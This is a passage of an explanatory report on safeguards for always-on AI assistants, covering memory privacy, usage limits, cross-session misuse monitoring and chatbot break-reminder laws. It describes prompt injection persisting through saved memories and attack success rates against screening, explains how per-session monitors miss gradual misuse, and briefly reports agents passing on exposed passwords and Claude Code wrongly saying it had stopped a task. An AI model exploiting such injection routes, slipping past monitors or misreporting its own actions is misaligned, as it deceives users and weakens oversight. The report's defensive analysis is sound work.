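If p is 0.25%, this comes to 9.5% after 40 messages and 39% after 200. GPT-5's actual figure after five attempts at each of the 40 tasks was 25.1%, which suggests that some facts are much more likely to leak than others. Someone checking a single conversation would have found almost nothing wrong. A limit on leaks per session would also miss the accumulated leaks, because recipients keep what they learned in earlier sessions.

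Telling GPT-5 to be careful reduced the leaks but also the useful information. Letting a model reason before it answered worked better, cutting leaks with almost no loss of useful information in a test on Qwen-3. Training can also help. *It Takes Two* (2026) ran the same benchmark on a small Qwen model, which had leaked about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks. The paper's training method kept that figure below 5%.

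Goel and colleagues compared memory systems in November 2026, using the newer GPT-5.6 Luna to write 729 messages with each. Between 58% and 72% of the messages written with memory contained something private, compared with 3% of those written without it. These rates are not directly comparable with GPT-5's lower ones, because they count messages with at least one leak instead of individual facts. The researchers also switched off the model's reasoning and used a second AI model to grade the results, without checking its grades against human judgement.

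A filter added to MilaMem used a language model to check each memory before it reached the agent and withhold sensitive information unless the task clearly needed it. The share of messages with a leak fell from 58% to 32%, while the share of helpful messages fell only from 75% to 70%. The filter works without a session boundary because it checks each use of a fact separately.

A second filter controlled what MilaMem stored, following instructions such as "Do not retain the user's health information." It reduced how much the system could recall of what the user had asked it not to keep from all of it to at most 16%, but the system also lost 16% of the facts it had permission to keep. A user with a serious allergy might prefer to risk a leak rather than have the system lose that fact.

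### Instructions that stay in memory

Memory can also carry the effects of a prompt injection into later conversations. In a prompt injection, an AI system reads a document, message or web page and wrongly treats text in it as an instruction. Without memory, the planted text usually stops having an effect when the conversation ends. An assistant with memory may save it, for instance as a note that the user prefers a certain shop. In later conversations the note looks like any other preference, although the user never expressed it and may have forgotten the page it came from.

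Information can cross between tasks even without an attack. KC and colleagues recount a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left notes in an outside storage service during internal security tests. Agents working on other tasks found the notes and passed on exposed passwords.

Goel and colleagues tried 360 attacks of six types on MilaMem. With no screening, the planted memory influenced 60% of the agent's answers. This fell to 15% when a language model screened memories before storage, 18% when it screened them at recall instead, and 11% when it did both. If the two checks had failed independently, only about 4% of the attacks would have worked, so both checks seem to miss many of the same attacks, perhaps because a language model makes the judgement each time. The researchers inserted the harmful memories directly. An outside attacker would first have to get the assistant to save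 them, so these rates probably overstate the risk from any one web page.

Screening misses some attacks, so an assistant also needs ways to limit the damage, such as recording where each memory came from. Software could then treat a sentence from a web page as information about that page, and never as an instruction or as the user's own wish. The system has to keep this record when it tidies its memory, because merging a planted note with genuine preferences could make the note look trustworthy. The record would also let someone who discovers a malicious page remove every conclusion drawn from it. *Always-On Agents* found that public interfaces provide less information about the sources of derived memories than about viewing and deleting saved ones.

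Users can also review what the assistant has stored, but asking it for a list is not enough. In tests by Goel and colleagues, agents' accounts of their own memory scored between 66% and 84% for completeness and accuracy. A screen that shows the stored entries directly would avoid that problem. It would be most useful if it listed recent entries from outside sources first, since few people will read hundreds of their own preferences.

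Expiry protects people who never check what their assistant remembers. An assistant could drop anything it learned from a web page or a stranger's email after two weeks unless the user chose to keep it, much as Recap can drop summaries that nobody saves. This would also limit attacks that stay inactive until a particular topic comes up. But encountering the same text again must not restart the two weeks. Otherwise a weekly newsletter could keep a planted instruction in memory indefinitely, just as an agent's visits can keep a web session open while its user is asleep.

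## Limits on how much an assistant may be used

Companies limit how much an assistant may be used to share computing capacity among their customers, slow down people who abuse the service, and contain an agent that goes wrong while nobody is watching. Each purpose requires counting something different, so a single counter would work badly for all three.

### What to count

The amount of computing used is the best measure for sharing capacity, because requests vary so much. OpenAI estimates that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages in five hours to GPT-6 Astra, a powerful model, or 350 to 3,000 to the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. A single limit of 100 messages would allow too much use of Astra and too little of Luna.

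In April 2026, Google allowed subscribers to its AI Pro plan up to 100 prompts a day on its Pro model. In May it switched adults to limits based on the amount of computing used, which depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features it uses and the length of the chat. Subscribers soon complained that a handful of prompts used up their allowance, and Quartz (2026) reported that Google responded by capping how much any one prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro could use. Limits based on computing are fairer than limits on the number of prompts, but users find them harder to predict.

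A limit meant to slow abuse should count requests, because someone guessing a password gains from every attempt, however little computing it takes. Windows Recall follows this principle by limiting how fast anyone can search its snapshots.

Neither measure works well for containing an agent. Suppose a man tells his assistant to reply to anyone who emails about his party, and a guest has given her own assistant a similar instruction. The two assistants answer each other all night and exchange 400 emails by morning. Because the emails are short, they might use little of his computing allowance. An agent could also transfer his savings to a stranger with a single request.

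To contain an agent, a developer should set a separate cap on each kind of action that has consequences, such as payments, messages and deletions. A cap of five messages a day to any one person would have ended the email exchange within minutes. The mail system should count the messages, because enforcement, as with permissions, should not depend on the model.

### How an allowance refills

Suppose a service allows 50 requests a day. With a fixed window, the count returns to zero at a set time, such as midnight. This is easy to explain, but a user can send 50 requests at 23:59 and another 50 at 00:01. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this, because the requests from 23:59 still count until 23:59 the next day. But the service has to store the time of each request, and a user who sends all 50 at once has to wait a full day for more.

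A token bucket refills gradually. The bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens an hour until it is full. Each request uses one token, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty. In any period of t hours, a user can therefore make at most

B + rt

requests. If B is 20 and r is 10, she can make 20 requests at once and then one every six minutes, or 260 in a day.

That total is correct only if her whole account shares one bucket. If her phone, laptop and watch each have their own, she can make 780 requests a day. A shared counter fixes this, but a device can't check it while offline. The developer could instead give each device a third of the allowance, which keeps the total at 260, but someone who uses only her phone would then get about 87.

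A limit of 50 requests per session can allow more use than a limit of 260 a day. A user who opens 12 sessions in a day can make 600 requests, and one whose kitchen assistant starts a new session at each wake word would be allowed 1,500 after waking it 30 times. Someone who keeps a single session open all day gets only 50. A program can also get around the limit by opening sessions automatically.

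### Published limits in late 2026

The main published limits mostly avoid this problem, because none of the allowances below refills when a user starts a new conversation.

| Service | What it limits | When the allowance returns |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's server-based features | Requests, with limits that may vary with complexity and demand | Daily |
| Gemini apps, including Spark | Computing cost, and 15 Spark tasks at once | Every five hours, up to a weekly limit |
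| ChatGPT Work and Codex, on the Plus plan | Usage, which depends on the model and the task | Five hours after the first message, up to a weekly limit |
| Claude, on most paid plans | Usage, which depends on the model, the features and the length of the chat | Five hours after the first message, up to a weekly limit |

Anthropic calls Claude's five-hour allowance a "session limit" and shows it to users under "Current session". In this sense, a session starts with a message and ends five hours later, whether or not the user is still there. The website, the desktop app and Claude Code all draw on the same allowance, so a user can't get more by switching devices. Anthropic suggests starting a new conversation when the allowance runs low, but only because long chats use it up faster.

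The argument in the first section began with the claim that several safety rules count or reset per session. These usage limits are per-session only in name, because they measure time, which can still be measured when the assistant is ambient.

A five-hour window still allows bursts of use. If it began at 09:00, the user can use up most of the allowance at 13:55 and a fresh one at 14:05. The window also limits people more than agents. Someone who works from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays opens about ten windows a week, whereas an agent that never stops could use up 33. The weekly limit therefore matters more for background work.

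OpenAI removed the five-hour windows from Work, its tool for longer jobs, and Codex, its coding agent, but restored them for Plus subscribers on 25 August. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reports that the company wanted to manage its computing resources, and that casual users had often exceeded their weekly limit by accident. OpenAI exempts its more expensive Pro plans from the five-hour windows, and Anthropic exempts verified accounts on its Ultra plan. These exemptions make more sense as a way to sell capacity than as a way to contain agents, because the exempt customers are probably the most likely to leave an agent running overnight, and a faulty one could use a large part of a week's allowance by morning.

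Google limits simultaneous work too. In April it let subscribers to its most expensive plan make 200 requests a day to Gemini Agent, an earlier feature for multi-step jobs, and run three tasks at once. Google now allows 15 Spark tasks at once, and a scheduled task will not start if 15 are already running. The cap limits how many tasks can go wrong together, but not how much damage each can do. It could also block harmless work. If tasks waiting for the user's approval count as running, 15 of them would stop her 08:00 news digest from running.

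The April limits on screen automation in Android ranged from 5 requests a day without a subscription to 120 a day on the most expensive plan. Google describes the limit as daily but says it will tell users how many requests they have left "for the month", so a user who sees the warning may not know when the limit resets.

Apple's limits are the least specific. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) reported in September that Siri AI would have a daily limit and that users would be able to pay for more access in the future. Apple has published no numbers, and lists system demand among the factors that may change the limit. Apple also applies daily limits to Siri Recap and Live Rewind, so if a wearer schedules Recap for the whole working day, it may stop early because the limit has been reached.

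### Who pays for work nobody asked for

A person who types a question knows that she is using her allowance, but an ambient assistant may also use it without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises help "before you ask". In one of its examples, a Dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The first two steps use computing power before the user has agreed to anything, and most such checks will presumably find nothing.

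Background work can also use up the allowance before the user needs it. Suppose the woman in the restaurant case has the token bucket described above, full at 21:04. Her assistant checks the booking site every ten minutes, which uses six tokens an hour. The bucket gains ten an hour, so it stays nearly full. If the assistant also starts checking the price of her television every ten minutes, the two jobs use 12 tokens an hour and the bucket loses two. It is empty by about 07:00, when she wakes up and asks about the weather.

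A separate budget for background work would prevent this. If the developer gave background work eight of the ten tokens an hour, each job could check every 15 minutes, and the woman would wake to a full bucket of her own. The longer gap between checks would make it slightly more likely that another diner takes the table first. During the day she would have 20 requests and then only two an hour, unless the developer let her borrow tokens that the background jobs had not used.

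According to McNeal's *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (2026), OpenAI already counts a Dot's usage separately from the user's default usage and has extended the Dots' limits "for now". Google's Spark, by contrast, draws on the same allowance as ordinary Gemini use.

A system with separate budgets needs a rule for which budget each job counts against. The woman asked for the restaurant search but not for the television check, although both ran while she slept. Assigning jobs by who started them seems fairer than assigning them by when they ran. The rule would also have to cover jobs started by other people. Since an email can trigger a Spark job, a stranger who sends 200 fake booking confirmations might use up the user's allowance. A cap on how often each trigger can fire would limit the damage.

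Some services start charging money once an allowance runs out. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* explains that Work and Codex can then draw automatically on credits the user has bought. A saved instruction such as "ask me before using credits" does not add an approval step, though a user could easily believe it does because the assistant follows her other instructions. Spending limits have to be part of the billing system. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes one such limit, a monthly cap that users can also set to unlimited.

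A warning is a poor substitute for a cap because the person it notifies may be asleep. OpenAI offers developers both spending alerts, which only notify them, and hard limits, which can stop requests.

OpenAI also gives some users saved resets, each of which refills an allowance early. Users can authorise the assistant itself to use one when 10% or less of the allowance remains. This is convenient if the limit exists to share capacity and the user has earned extra. But if the user was relying on the allowance to stop a faulty agent, three saved resets would let the agent do up to four times as much before it stopped.

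Automatic safety reviews that run in the background should arguably be free and not count towards usage limits, because users would otherwise have a reason to switch them off. OpenAI does not charge for these reviews in Work and Codex or count them towards the limits.

### When the allowance runs out

Losing access to an assistant is usually a nuisance, but it can be worse for someone who depends on it to read medicine labels or call a taxi home at night. Google advises against using screen automation in emergencies, although the reason it gives is that Gemini makes mistakes, not that a user might reach a limit. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* recommends that apps tell people when they have reached their daily quota and offer them a way to buy more access.

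A system that limits use can reserve some capacity for urgent requests. If users decide what is urgent, they have an incentive to mark everything urgent, and if a model decides, they will learn which wording gets a request classified as urgent. Reserving capacity for particular functions is simpler. AiSeek's *OpenAI combines Chat and Work limits for a small group* (2026) describes a trial in which Chat and Work share one allowance, but conversations in ChatGPT's Instant mode remain available after it runs out. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* reported that OpenAI planned to extend the shared allowance to more plans in December.

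Running a function on the device is another way to keep it available. The watch that limits daily use of Siri Recap can also recognise sirens and alarms, which is especially useful to deaf people, and all the processing for this happens on the watch and phone. Apple's on-device language model works offline, and its developer guide lists no usage limit for the model. However, the model can handle only an eighth as much text as the one on Apple's servers, so it might be able to process a medicine label but not a long hospital letter.

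Commands to stop and undo should never count towards a limit. Otherwise a faulty agent could use up the allowance its owner needs to tell it to stop.

A limit can also interrupt an agent partway through a task. Suppose an assistant is booking a weekend trip and reaches its limit after buying a non-refundable flight but before booking the hotel, which then fills up. The user would have been better off if the assistant had never started. OpenAI warns that a task can use up allowance even if it never finishes, so the user may have lost part of their allowance as well as the price of the flight.

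The assistant could avoid this by stopping only where it can leave the job without causing harm. Before buying the flight, it would check that it has enough allowance left to book the hotel too, and wait if it doesn't. But it is hard to predict how much allowance a job will use. OpenAI's estimates for Astra vary ninefold, so an assistant that set aside enough for the worst case would often postpone jobs it could have finished.

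Letting a task overrun its limit is more practical. An OpenAI credit balance can go below zero if a task starts while the balance is positive and other work uses up the credits before the task finishes. Later purchases pay off the debt. When a limit exists to share capacity, a small overrun does little harm, and the company can subtract it from the next allowance.

A limit on consequential actions should hold even when it interrupts a task. An assistant that keeps buying the same flight may never reach a safe stopping point, and every extra purchase makes things worse. If the user has capped her assistant at two payments a day, the payment system should refuse the third even if this leaves her trip without a hotel. The assistant can then tell her what it has bought and what is missing, and she can decide whether to allow another payment.

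## Detecting misuse and errors that build up over time

A cap of two payments a day blocks the third payment, but it doesn't check whether the first two made sense together. To check that, a human reviewer or a classifier (a program that sorts activity into acceptable and suspicious) has to judge a stretch of activity as a whole. That stretch, called the monitoring window, could be one message, one conversation, or everything an account did in the past 30 days.

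Suppose an assistant orders a family's groceries every week and, to be on the safe side, buys 5% more than the week before. After 26 weeks, the family is buying three and a half times as much food as at the start. A check that compares each order with the previous week's would never flag the increase, because each step is small, but comparing it with the order from six months earlier would almost certainly reveal the problem.

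Nobody in that example meant any harm. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a paper on risks in long agent tasks, includes similar test cases. In one, a supplier's claim that the finance department has approved a transfer is recorded as unverified. The agent drops the word "unverified" when it condenses its notes, and a later step releases the money. In another, an agent receives permission to export a partner's records. An update withdraws the permission, but the agent relies on its old notes and exports the records anyway. To a reviewer who saw only the last step of either case, the agent would appear to have approval.

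People can also misuse an assistant across separate conversations, none of which looks alarming alone. A monitor that starts afresh with each conversation is likely to miss both kinds of problem. This matters more for an ambient assistant, whose conversations may last a few seconds and which does much of its work outside any conversation.

### A score that fades

A system can look further back without rereading everything if it keeps a running total. Suppose a classifier gives each day's activity a suspicion score x, and a score of 1 is serious enough to alert a reviewer. The system also calculates

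S(t) = 0.9 S(t − 1) + x(t),

where S(t) is the total on day t. Each day it keeps 90% of yesterday's total and adds today's score, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches 1. An event loses half its weight in about a week and 96% of it in a month.

Suppose one user is slowly working towards something harmful and scores 0.2 a day, while another, a crime novelist, scores 0.15 a day for questions about poisons. A check that looked at one day at a time would never flag either of them.

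| Day | Total for the misuser | Total for the novelist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 1.04 (alarm) | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 1.37 | 1.03 (alarm) |
| Long run | Approaches 2.00 | Approaches 1.50 |

The running total catches the misuser on day 7, but it also flags the novelist on day 11. The developer could avoid flagging her by raising the alarm level to 1.5, which her total approaches but never reaches, but the system would then not catch the misuser until day 14. Making the score fade faster doesn't work here, because if the system kept only 80% of the total each day, neither user's total would ever reach 1. If the misuser also scored 0.15 a day, the two totals would be identical, so no setting could separate them and somebody would have to look at what each person was doing.

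The score should also fade with elapsed time. If the system multiplied the score by 0.9 after every conversation instead of once a day, someone who spoke to a kitchen assistant 30 times a day would start each morning with about 4% of the previous morning's total. The score would then cover little more than one day, even though the developer meant it to cover a much longer period.

Monitors for agents use similar arithmetic. *DreamGuard* (2026) gives each proposed action one score for immediate danger and another for risk that is building up. It smooths the second score with a fading average. For the same inputs and a fade of 0.9, this average is exactly a tenth of S, though it counts in actions instead of days. It also takes a plain average over recent actions, so that a short burst of risk stays visible. The separate score for immediate danger is important because an agent about to empty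 a bank account should not be rated safer for having done nothing risky in the past week.

*CURA* (2026) sets alarm thresholds for agents that operate a computer through its screen, using signals such as how unfamiliar the screen looks and how much text the agent produces. The developer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, and CURA uses statistical tests to find a threshold that should stay within it. This guarantee holds only while successful tasks resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and it does not cover how many failures the alarm will catch. Even if only 1% of successful tasks set off the alarm, an assistant that completes 100 tasks successfully each day will interrupt its user needlessly about once a day.

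### How much a longer window helps

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared monitoring by session with monitoring by user on 336 test scenarios. An AI model that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the harmful cases, while their own system, Magnet, caught 75.0%.

The system uses an expert-written checklist of the abilities that each kind of harm requires. After each session, a model reviews only what the assistant produced and ticks any abilities it finds. The ticks accumulate across a user's sessions, and the system flags the user when they cover enough of the list for any one harm. It ignores users' stated reasons because people can give any reason they like.

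The longer window probably also raised the number of false alarms. The published percentages are consistent with 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. If that was the split, the session-by-session monitor would have caught 75 harmful cases with 3 false alarms, and Magnet would have caught 126 with 6.

Six false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios would be a serious problem in practice, because real misuse is much rarer than it was in the test. If 100 of a service's million users were misusing it, Magnet would, at the same rates, flag 75 of them along with about 36,000 innocent people. Some of the harmless test scenarios were failed attempts at misuse, so ordinary users would presumably set off fewer alarms. But even at a tenth of the false alarm rate, the system would flag nearly 50 innocent users for every real case it caught. A flag can therefore justify a closer look, but not an automatic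 ban.

Magnet's ticks also never expire. This helps catch a patient misuser, but the novelist would keep every tick from every book she has researched, and after a few years they might cover one of the lists. A developer could let old ticks lapse, but would then miss slower misuse. Isak and Dressman studied only two kinds of harm, and their method finds only harms that experts have described in advance. They also left out assistants with memory. Memory could make evidence easier for a monitor to find, but it also gives an attacker something lasting to corrupt.

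A longer window doesn't help much if the monitor can't pick out what matters in it. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a model that judged one session at a time with one that read the full log of every session in order. The share of attacks each caught fell by about half when the test moved to attacks visible only across sessions, even though the full log fitted easily into the model's context. A third design, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments, did best. This is an early result, because each test set had only 54 scenarios and all the judging models came from one family.

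Azarafrooz also counts false alarms separately for plainly innocent activity and for innocent activity that resembles an attack, such as the novelist's. Other researchers should do the same, because a monitor tested only on plainly innocent activity would look better than it is.

### What developers say they do

OpenAI and Anthropic both investigate misuse across conversations and accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that connecting accounts and patterns of behaviour sometimes revealed links between activities that had seemed unrelated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says the company concentrates on patterns instead of isolated interactions. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), investigators treated a group of accounts as one operation. Part of the evidence came from work reports that the accounts' users had asked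 ChatGPT to edit, which described their aims and their understanding of how platforms detect them. Editing a report is an ordinary request, so a check on the type of request would probably have let these through.

Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, it summarised the observed activity and gave the person behind it a risk score from 0 to 100. To find patterns in large volumes of conversations, Anthropic has combined classifiers with hierarchical summarisation and Clio, a tool that groups conversation summaries by topic so that analysts can study trends without reading every chat. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from partners and public sources as well as the company's own detection tools. A tip can therefore start an investigation into an account whose score never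 crossed a threshold, provided the company still has records of the account's activity.

These reports describe operations that the companies caught. They can't show how many others the companies missed, and they don't give the number of innocent accounts the companies suspected.

An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used one victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to target other organisations. A running score for that account would have mixed the victim's ordinary work with the attacker's activity. One person may also use several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model, so each company sees only part of it.

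### Keeping the evidence for 30 days

Detecting problems that build up over time requires keeping records of past use. By default, OpenAI keeps logs from its developer service for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic had allowed some organisations to use its models with no data retention, but since 9 June 2026 it has generally required 30 days of retention for its most capable class of models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

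The system can compute the running total described above from yesterday's total and today's score, so it could delete everything else each night instead of keeping 30 days of conversations. But if the total sets off an alarm, somebody needs those conversations to decide whether the alarm was right. If the system has kept only the number 1.03 from the novelist's month, she has no way to clear herself.

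Many businesses objected to the retention rule, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a system to address this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets the customer store the data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses "a rolling window of traffic" and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, while the customer sees the full alert. Besides misuse, the post mentions the risk that an agent keeps acting after being told to stop.

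Both designs depend on the customer not being the person under suspicion. A bank can investigate an employee, but in a household, the account holder who receives the alert may be the person misusing the assistant. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals among the unsolved problems of such systems. When OpenAI can't see the content, a customer contesting a decision may have to hand over the material the system was built to hide.

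### When nobody can join the requests together

Apple has given up much of its ability to review past activity from its servers. The random identifier on Siri request data changes several times an hour, even for people who volunteer their audio and conversations to improve Siri. Private Cloud Compute doesn't keep requests or answers. Apple may record the approximate size of a request, the features involved and the time it took, but doesn't link these details to an account.

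If the identifier changes every 20 minutes, one person's day would look to a central monitor like the activity of up to 72 unrelated new users. A misuser's total would reset at each change, so it would never cover more than 20 minutes of activity. Apple may keep such data for two years, but that doesn't extend the period covered if nobody can tell which records belong to the same person.

A strong argument for this design is that if Apple can't assemble someone's history from these records, neither can a dishonest employee or a thief who breaks in. How much the missing history matters depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that sets timers hardly needs a month-long window. One that spends money needs it more, but the user's bank also sees the payments and can look for fraud. The hardest cases are those where no other organisation has a record, such as a long series of questions.

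Identifiers could also change more slowly. For companies that manage many devices, Chung and Badhe propose an event log that leaves out messages and screenshots and replaces each recipient with a code. Analysts can see when the same recipient appears twice within a comparison period, but the code changes before the next period begins. The log marks missing observations so that a device that stops reporting isn't counted as safe. Chung and Badhe have not measured how well the log would detect misuse or errors.

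A monitoring window can't be longer than the life of an identifier. If the scoring example used identifiers that lasted a week, the misuser would reach 1.04 on the last day of his first full week, while the novelist would never get above 0.78. The privacy measure would therefore also prevent a false alarm about the novelist, but only because her earlier scores are lost when the identifier changes. A misuser who scored 0.15 a day would avoid an alarm in the same way.

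### Checks on the device

A phone already holds its owner's history, so it could calculate the running total itself and send nothing to the company. Separate totals on a phone, laptop and watch would each miss activity on the other devices, but Apple already syncs Siri conversations between a user's devices in an encrypted form it can't read, and it could sync the total the same way.

It is hard to decide who should receive the alarm. If the assistant has been inflating the grocery order, only the owner needs to know. If the owner is misusing the assistant, alerting him achieves nothing. Alerting the company would make the phone report on its owner, and because misuse is so rare, most of the people reported would probably be innocent. On-device checks are therefore a good way to deal with agents' errors but a poor way to deal with deliberate misuse. They also can't link several people's accounts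 to a single operation, as the companies' investigators do.

### Short-lived summaries

A company can also keep a brief note instead of the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and separates them from the memory that personalises replies. For now they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

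In OpenAI's tests of risk that emerged across conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These are relative increases, and OpenAI does not give the starting rates. A 52% increase could mean a rise from 50% to 76% or from 10% to about 15%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

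The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A small mistake can do more damage in a note than in a chat, because it may affect every later conversation that touches on the subject. A summary that recorded the novelist's interest in poisons but left out the novel would repeat the error of the agent that dropped "unverified". Deleting the note after a few weeks limits how long such a mistake can affect her. If she could read the note, she could correct it, but a real misuser could also see what the system had noticed.

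### Logs the user can read

Microsoft published principles for AI agents with its Windows preview. They require agents to log their activities, and Windows should be able to verify these actions with a "tamper-evident audit log". Under the principles, users should also be able to review a plan's steps, approve the plan and watch it being carried out. The preview does not yet meet all of these goals.

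A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to store a digital fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one. If somebody alters Tuesday's entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in Wednesday's. Someone could still delete the newest entries or rebuild the whole chain, so a copy of the latest fingerprint has to be kept where the agent can't reach it.

The fingerprints also can't reveal an action that was never logged. The software that sends the email or makes the payment should therefore write the log entry, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as when Claude Code wrongly said it had stopped a task.

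Apple offers a partial version of such a log. Users can turn on and export a report that lists the requests their device sent to Private Cloud Compute, including those from a watch. Chung and Badhe point out that a report exported afterwards doesn't prove the user was notified before the assistant acted, and can't show how long an outside service kept the data.

Few people will read a list of several thousand actions. The log would be more useful if it compared periods. For example, it could show that this week's groceries cost $213 and that the same order cost $60 six months ago. The family could then catch the mistake in seconds without sending anything to a company.

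A detailed log is also a new record of the user's life. Chung and Badhe say designers must keep it small, restrict access to it and delete it on a schedule. They mention survivors of abuse, who may share a device with someone who searches the assistant's history. An entry like "booked an appointment at the clinic" could endanger them. Anyone who wants to read the log should first have to pass a presence check, as with Windows Recall.

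## Break reminders and other rules on the user's wellbeing

An assistant that does what its user asks can still be bad for her, for instance if she talks to it every evening instead of seeing friends. New York, California and China now require some AI services to show reminders after two or three hours of use. The EU requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but sets no timer. All four rules depend on when an interaction begins, and the timed reminders also depend on whether it is still going.

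### California's three hours

California's SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), became law on 13 October 2025. If operators know a user is a minor, they must by default remind that user to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human, "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions". The law does not require timed reminders for adults.

The act defines seven terms, but "continuing" and "interaction" are not among them. Lawyers and analysts have paraphrased the rule differently. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) refers to "ongoing interactions", the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* to "sustained interactions", and the law firm ZwillGen to "continuous use". These paraphrases could give different results for a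 teenager who chats on and off all afternoon, which is arguably an ongoing interaction but hardly continuous use.

By definition, a companion chatbot must be able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". An interaction is therefore shorter than a relationship and has to end at some point, but the legislature left companies to decide when. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, so a cautious company might treat interactions as lasting a long time and send more reminders.

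It is also unclear whether the act covers an assistant built into an operating system. The act defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is capable of meeting a user's social needs. Because this definition depends on what the system can do, a phone assistant that remembers its user and chats sympathetically might qualify even if most people use it only for tasks such as checking the weather.

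The act excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but a general assistant does more than that. It also excludes a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice assistant, provided it doesn't sustain a relationship across interactions or produce replies likely to stir emotions. This exemption doesn't cover phones, and a kitchen speaker could lose it if a software update gave the speaker persistent memory and a warmer manner.

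### New York's once-a-day allowance

New York's rule took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). It requires that users of every age be told they are not communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), this notice is due at the start of any interaction with an AI companion, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice doesn't have to suggest a break.

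An earlier bill in the New York State Senate had no once-a-day allowance for the opening notice, so someone who woke an AI companion 30 times a day could have been told 30 times that it was a computer program unable to feel human emotion. The allowance suits an ambient assistant much better, because a day has a clear end even when a conversation doesn't. But it applies only to the opening notice, and the three-hour reminder still depends on the undefined word "continuing".

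New York's penalties are easier to calculate than California's because a court can count days of violation without deciding how many interactions took place. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, and users can't sue under the law themselves, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York lawmaker Alex Bores says that people start to treat a chatbot as human even when they know it isn't, and he hopes the reminders will interrupt that process before users become attached. If that is the purpose, three hours is an odd trigger, because somebody could become attached through 20 minutes of intimate conversation each night and get only the opening notice.

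### China's two hours

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises Article 18 as requiring a reminder for every two consecutive hours of use, but only for users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the interim measures (2026) lists two separate duties. If a user seems dependent, the provider must prominently tell them that the content comes from an AI. The provider must also remind all users, after every two hours of continuous use, to watch how long they are using the service.

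The second reading is probably right, because the translation gives the full text rather than a summary. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, also lists the timed reminders and the dependence pop-ups as separate measures.

Under the draft, providers would also have shown a pop-up when a user first used the service or logged in again, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. On an assistant tied to a phone's account, that might have happened once in the life of the device. The final Article 18 leaves this pop-up out.

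The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft could cover only companions or almost all chatbots. The final version covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve such interaction. This is clear enough for a spreadsheet helper, but the text doesn't specify how much comfort would turn a work assistant into an emotional service, for example if it arranges meetings in the morning and comforts its user after a break-up at night.

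China also requires providers to end a conversation promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, using a voice command or typing a keyword, and bars them from continuing to talk to hold the user back. In a study of farewells on six popular companion apps, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that more than a third of goodbyes received an emotionally manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt. If an assistant also does background work, "stop" could mean that it should stop talking or that it should also cancel a task such as a restaurant search, so it would have to ask or offer separate commands.

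*Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (Xin, 2026) compares China's draft with the two American laws. In Xin's account, the American approach lets adults decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervenes mainly to prevent self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people. New York's notice fits this description because it states a fact and lets the user decide what to do. California's break reminder fits less well, although it applies only to minors.

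### One day under three laws

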